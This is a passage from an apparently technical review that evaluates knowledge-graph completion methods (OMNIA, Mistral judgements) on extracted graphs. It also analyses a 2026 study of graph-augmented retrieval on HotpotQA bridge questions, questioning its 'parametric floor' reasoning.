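| Socio-Economic, extracted by a language model | 12,347 | 1,186 (10%) | 607 (5%) |

OMNIA therefore does worst on the kind of graph that motivated it. The Socio-Economic graph has 17,175 different relations for 64,417 triples, an average of fewer than four triples per relation, so two entities seldom share both a relation and a tail. In a denser part of the same graph, OMNIA proposed 30% of the deleted triples.

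Mistral's judgements show the same weakness. On 500 candidates per graph, half of them true, its best F1 was 0.91 for CoDEx-M, 0.86 for FB15k-237 and 0.68 for Socio-Economic, the extracted graph. Approving every candidate would score 0.67, so 0.68 is hardly better than no check. Four of the simpler methods in the comparison scored higher on the extracted graph, the best reaching 0.74.

The score of 0.91 would also not hold in real use, where true candidates are rare. After the TransE filter, about 2.6 million candidates remain for CoDEx-M, and only one in 520 is a deleted triple. If Mistral accepts 91% of the true candidates and rejects 91% of the false ones, it will add about 4,600 of the deleted triples and 235,000 other triples. Some of these others may be true facts missing from CoDEx-M, but probably not most. Judging all 2.6 million candidates at the measured speed of about six seconds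 each would take one machine more than six months.

OMNIA doesn't return to the documents, so the triples it adds have no source, like those that Explore-over-Graph predicts. This seems a missed opportunity when the text contains the missing fact. Searching the text when a fact is missing from the graph, as TGComplete does, should work better for extracted graphs than it did for Freebase, because TGComplete's Wikipedia collection didn't state many of the Freebase facts. Deleting triples at random doesn't test this, because it removes facts regardless of how the text expresses them. The annotated documents that Nishida and colleagues used would make a better test, since they show which stated facts a model fails to extract.

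### Accuracy with and without the evidence

A system can also use the extracted graph only to find passages and then answer from the text. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with putting triples in the prompt, using 50 "bridge" questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs two Wikipedia articles, with the first leading to the second. For example, finding the population of the city where Apple has its headquarters requires the article on Apple to identify Cupertino and the article on Cupertino for the number.

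GPT-4o-mini extracted the graph from the articles. The researchers kept the questions, the search index and the answering models the same, and changed only how the system used the graph:

- The baseline retrieves the three passages most similar to the question and doesn't use the graph.
- "+KG" adds up to eight triples to the prompt, all of them from articles that the baseline has already retrieved.
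- "+KGret" adds no triples. It looks up the question's entities in the graph and adds up to two passages from other articles connected with them.

Evidence counts as complete if the system has retrieved something from both of the needed articles. The accuracies are averages over four language models.

| Version | Questions with complete evidence | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, incomplete | Accuracy, all |
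|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22% | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.485 |
| +KG | 22% | 0.977 | 0.372 | 0.505 |
| +KGret | 46% | 0.913 | 0.435 | 0.655 |

The baseline was almost always right when it had both articles, but only 11 of the 50 questions had both. Of its 200 answers, 97 were correct, and 54 of those came without complete evidence. Jonah and colleagues call its accuracy without complete evidence, 0.346, a "parametric floor". They reason that retrieval can't explain these correct answers, so a system would get about this share right from memory even when its search fails.

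Memory may explain only part of the 0.346. One of the two articles may still have been in the prompt, and if it was the one on Cupertino, a model could read off the population without seeing the article on Apple. Jonah and colleagues acknowledge that such partial clues may have helped. They had instructed the models to answer only from the supplied evidence or abstain. Under a similar instruction, the models in Canedo's study scored 3.5 when they had no facts. The questions and models differ, but the gap suggests that partial evidence helped considerably.

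To support the memory explanation, Jonah and colleagues cite questions about scientific pages from the PubLayNet collection, where accuracy without complete evidence was zero. The published averages suggest that this figure is based on only about three questions. Each question also needed just one page, so incomplete evidence meant that the system had retrieved nothing from the right source. Running the HotpotQA questions with no passages would directly measure accuracy without any evidence.

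The rise from 0.346 to 0.372 with +KG is four more correct answers out of 156. It can't show that the graph filled a gap, because the added triples only restate articles the system had already found. Adding the triples also made the answers less faithful to the evidence on average.

+KGret brings in new evidence and produced 34 more correct answers than the baseline, probably mostly on the 12 questions whose evidence it completed. Its score of 0.435 is harder to interpret because it covers only the 27 questions that remained incomplete, while the baseline's 0.346 covers 39. If the extra passages did nothing for those 27, the baseline must have answered only 7 of 48 attempts correctly on the other 12. That is possible, since Jonah and colleagues describe those 12 as harder. Comparing both versions on the same 27 questions would show whether the extra passages helped there.

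It is also unclear how much of the improvement needs a graph. +KGret can give the model five passages, while the baseline gives it three. On questions that name both articles, the extra passages hardly changed accuracy, so a longer prompt alone doesn't help. But the baseline already had complete evidence for 86% of those questions. Comparing +KGret with a baseline that retrieves the five most similar passages would show whether following the graph finds better evidence than retrieving more text.

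If +KGret holds up in that comparison, it has a practical advantage over searching for answers in the triples. It needs only a connection between an entity and an article, so a vague relation such as "associated with" does little harm. But it still depends on names. Jonah and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures happened because the graph and the question used different names for the same thing, such as "2019-ncov" and "sars-cov-2".
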